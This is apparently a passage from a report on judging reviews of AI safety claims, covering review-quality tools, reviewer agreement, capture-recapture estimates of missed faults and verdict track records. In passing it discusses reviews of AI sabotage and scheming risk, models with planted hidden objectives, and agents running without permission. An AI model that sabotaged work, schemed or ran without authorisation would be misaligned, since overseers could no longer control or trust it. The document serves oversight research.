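| Sound method of combining results | They explain how the pieces of evidence add up, and whether these share a weakness |
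| Bias considered in the conclusion | They give a weaker verdict where the evidence is weaker |
| Publication bias | They ask which tests the developer ran but did not report |

Some details don't transfer to AI. Medical reviewers look for publication bias with a statistical plot that needs at least ten studies, but an AI reviewer may have only one developer's tests. Asking the developer for a complete list of the tests it ran is a reasonable substitute. For AI claims, conflicts of interest should be added to the seven critical points, because the developer often controls the reviewers' access and sometimes their right to publish. Shea and colleagues let assessors change the critical list if they do so before they start.

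Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016) designed the other main tool, ROBIS, to detect bias in a review. The assessor looks for problems in how the reviewers decided which studies were eligible, found them, appraised them and combined them, and then judges the overall risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A review can have a low risk of bias even if every study in it is poor, as long as the reviewers allowed for that in their conclusions. Similarly, METR may have soundly reviewed weak evidence when it found that a survey of 16 employees could not support Anthropic's conclusion.

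Assessors using AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS don't always agree. Three pairs of raters tried AMSTAR 2 on 54 reviews, and 46 of their 50 agreement scores were moderate or better. In a small trial of ROBIS, two assessors gave the same rating in 26 of 40 cases and opposite ratings in four. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) reports that the two tools' overall ratings correlate strongly. But *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (Lunny, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 9 per cent of the reviews got conflicting verdicts from the two tools, such as high quality on one and high risk of bias on the other.

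Of the 200 reviews, 73 per cent fell into the two lowest AMSTAR 2 categories, and 81 per cent had a high risk of bias on ROBIS. People who review claims about AI systems have much less practice and no agreed standard, so their reviews are probably no better.

A good rating shows that the reviewers worked carefully, but they may still have reached the wrong conclusion. The rating also depends on what they wrote down. In the ROBIS trial, the two assessors agreed on 18 of 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews, which usually describe their methods in detail, but on only 8 of 20 for other reviews. A team could also describe an excellent procedure and carry it out badly, which would be a form of the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

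### Two committees and the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, have twice tested whether a second committee would reach the same decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organisers chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

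| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 | 203 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected if both committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print the 2014 rate as 25.0 per cent, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9.)

The small improvement in 2021 may not be real. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and these papers count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of papers.

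In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, a committee accepted only about 15 per cent of the papers that the other rejected, but both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many rejections by chance. They did about a third better than chance on both acceptances and rejections, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

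Even a unanimous committee could be unreliable. For 24 papers in 2021, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Discussion also did little to increase agreement between separate grant panels.

Safety reviewers might disagree less often than conference committees do. A conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so its committees have to choose among many papers of similar quality. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the borderline decisions as agreements, the rate of disagreement fell to 16 per cent. Reviewers should find it easier to agree on a safety claim that is clearly true or clearly false.

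Two committees can reach the same verdict and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree without choosing well. They also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited after seven years. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations among 414 accepted papers, though they did among rejected papers. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to see. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of merit.

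Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency, because it prevents the same kind of paper from being rejected every time. That argument is weaker for safety reviews. If each review team has a 30 per cent chance of approving a bad safety case, a developer that can ask three separate teams and publish only the review it likes best has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one approval.

### No clean test for AI safety claims

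There seems to be no published case of two teams independently reviewing the same AI safety claim. The closest is Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed. But METR received a draft of the internal team's review, and Anthropic (2025) edited the report "in coordination with both groups of reviewers". If both reviews contain the same criticism, a reader can't tell whether METR would have thought of it alone. METR also received an internal review in 2026, when it examined the argument about automated research.

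Sharing the draft probably made METR's review better, because METR could start from the faults that insiders had already found. The only drawback was that the two reviews could no longer test whether separate teams would find the same faults. An organiser could get both the better review and the test by having each team submit a list of faults before seeing the other's.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they published the report without waiting to settle the differences. This was useful because readers could see three opinions instead of one negotiated text. For the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review and had not used it. A team that the trust chose would have been a good candidate to give a separate second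 opinion.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can also be used to estimate how many faults are in a document. Biologists mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers read a safety case separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of the faults are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer also found half of all the faults in the document, the 10 are half of the total, which must be 20:

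12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to notice a fault the first one noticed than any other fault. This assumption fails when the reviewers have similar training. If the safety case contained 10 more faults, all in its virology, which neither reviewer understands, the reviewers would produce the same two lists and the same estimate of 20. The true total would be 30, and 14 faults would remain instead of 4.

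The estimate is also too low when the reviewers share some blind spots. If both mostly notice obvious faults, their lists overlap more. With 8 faults in common instead of 6, the estimate drops to 15. The reviewers would have found 14 faults and would think they had missed only one.

The formula can fail badly when the lists are not compiled independently, as in the review of DeepMind's scheming argument. DeepMind had noted 10 defeaters. The reviewers had read that list, so all 10 appeared in their own list of 20. The formula then gives a total of 10 × 20 / 10 = 20, which would mean that the reviewers had found every defeater.

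The estimate can be too high if reviewers divide the work or use different standards. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with only 3 papers in common. The formula gives about 169 papers with ethical problems, although the committees flagged only 42 between them. One more shared paper would have lowered the estimate to about 127, and one fewer would have raised it to 253. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag, so many of the 169 may not be missed problems.

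Planting faults, as researchers did with hidden objectives in models, avoids the need for two separate reviewers. If an organiser puts 10 errors into a copy of a safety case and a team catches 7, the organiser can directly estimate the team's success rate at 70%. However, people can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. If the organiser and the reviewers overlook the same kinds, the test won't reveal that weakness.

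### What happened after the verdicts

Anyone can compare a review's dated verdict with later events. The record of such verdicts about AI is short, and only some of them were specific enough to check.

| Date | Verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR: the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | No publicly known catastrophe |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is very low but not negligible | Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August |
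| February 2026 | Anthropic's rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic found a gap in its filters and revised the rating |
| May 2026 | METR: AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed |

The higher misalignment rating Anthropic gave in August is consistent with its February verdict. By August it was assessing newer models, and it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

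The verdict on known weapons is a clearer failure. ai.rud.is describes the revision as a retroactive downgrade because the old gap in the filters prompted it, not a new model. The revision is also the most useful kind of later event, since it exposed a mistake without anyone having to build a weapon.

METR was right that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, and this claim has the best record. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main products. METR judged that by October AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. People were still directing the research. Whether the faster pace is dangerous is still open.

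### Why a quiet year proves little

Most safety verdicts are about rare events, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the verdict was right. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. If the year passes without a catastrophe, we learn little about whose estimate was better, because the first reviewer gave that outcome a 99.9 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent.

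The quiet year favours the lower figure by 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.11, using the same ratio as for failed tests earlier. A reader who had thought the two figures equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 53 per cent. Five quiet years would raise this to 63 per cent. Passing 95 per cent would take 29 quiet years, which is longer than any AI model stays in use.

A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by a factor of 100. A track record can therefore show very quickly that a reviewer was reckless, but only if a catastrophe happens, and it takes decades to show that a reviewer was careful.

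Two other problems make track records hard to interpret. Reviewers may already have used the good outcome to reach their verdict. METR accepted in May that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk partly because the public had used it for months without trouble, so those months can't also count as a successful prediction. A warning may also prevent the event it describes. If a developer fixes its monitoring after a critical review and nothing goes wrong, the review may look alarmist even though it helped.

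Reviewers could build a useful record faster by making many small predictions with dates and probabilities. METR's warning in May that robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible" in the coming months is too vague to score. Somebody could score a forecast that gives a 30 per cent chance that, by December, a participating company will report an agent that kept running for a day without permission. Twenty such forecasts a year would soon show whether a reviewer is consistently too relaxed or too worried. They would still be weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges the risk of catastrophe, because someone who judges common incidents well may judge rare disasters badly.

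### Whether the person deciding understands the case

A rigorous review does little good if the person who acts on it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue in their August 2026 proposal that a safety case used to be fairly good evidence of understanding, because people had to understand a system to write one. It is weaker evidence when staff work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

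They propose checking whether the decision-maker understands four things:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe;
- the system itself and the setting in which people will use it;
- the decision and its context;
- why the decision is framed in that way, and not in some other.

The decision-maker should be able to explain each claim, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrives. At a hypothetical robotics company, an assessor might ask a manager what would happen if staff took a week, instead of an hour, to notice that an AI agent was inserting faulty code. A manager who had only memorised the summary would struggle to answer.

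The decision-maker then writes a short personal statement, structured like a small safety case, whose top claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. They list what they don't understand and whether it matters. They can rely on specialists for some points if they have good reason to. They should investigate any lingering unease, since it may point to a defeater that nobody has stated.

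A second document explains why the understanding is good enough. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether it is based on facts, and whether it fits what outsiders know. It also identifies simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. For example, a company might assume its monitoring is instantaneous. That does no harm if a faulty robot takes days to reach a customer, but it could be fatal if the robot is already working beside people.

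Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the robotics example and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument, which is encouraging. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to any, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from good preparation. A manager could also understand a safety case perfectly and still miss a fault that its writers missed. The proposal is best used alongside the four checks on the review itself.

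### Two reviews compared

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research and the review of DeepMind's scheming argument are among the most detailed public reviews of AI safety claims.

| | METR's May 2026 review | Review of DeepMind's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure? | Mostly, but with no mention of separate first readings | Mostly, but with little access to DeepMind |
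| Same verdict from another team? | Untested | Untested |
| Catches known faults? | Untested | Untested, though the team knows it left four doubts undeveloped |
| Supported by later events? | Yes on faster research; barely tested on catastrophe | Later events can't settle it |

Both teams' procedures would do well on many of the points adapted from AMSTAR 2. METR rated the claims on the same three dimensions it had used in October 2025, so it had not designed them to suit this report. It graded each disagreement, gave the dates of its exchanges with Anthropic and disclosed the company's veto. It also looked beyond Anthropic's evidence, and doing so changed its verdict. But METR chose which claims to rate, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of the evidence out of the public report.

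The DeepMind reviewers protected their independence better. Each first read the argument alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how two of them later checked its logic by taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. They also looked for counter-examples that DeepMind had not considered. A strict assessor would mark them down for their limited access and for including an inventor of the method they were testing.

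The DeepMind reviewers concluded that the argument did not justify its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. That conclusion could be correct even if the model never harms anyone. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate is the same kind of judgment. Only other people reading the same material can test such findings.

A new team could repeat the review of the DeepMind argument now, because the argument is public. Without reading the earlier review, the team could write its own list of defeaters. Comparing the two lists would test repeatability and give a rough minimum for the number of faults that both teams missed. Repeating METR's review properly would require the private documents that Anthropic gave METR, so Anthropic would have to agree.
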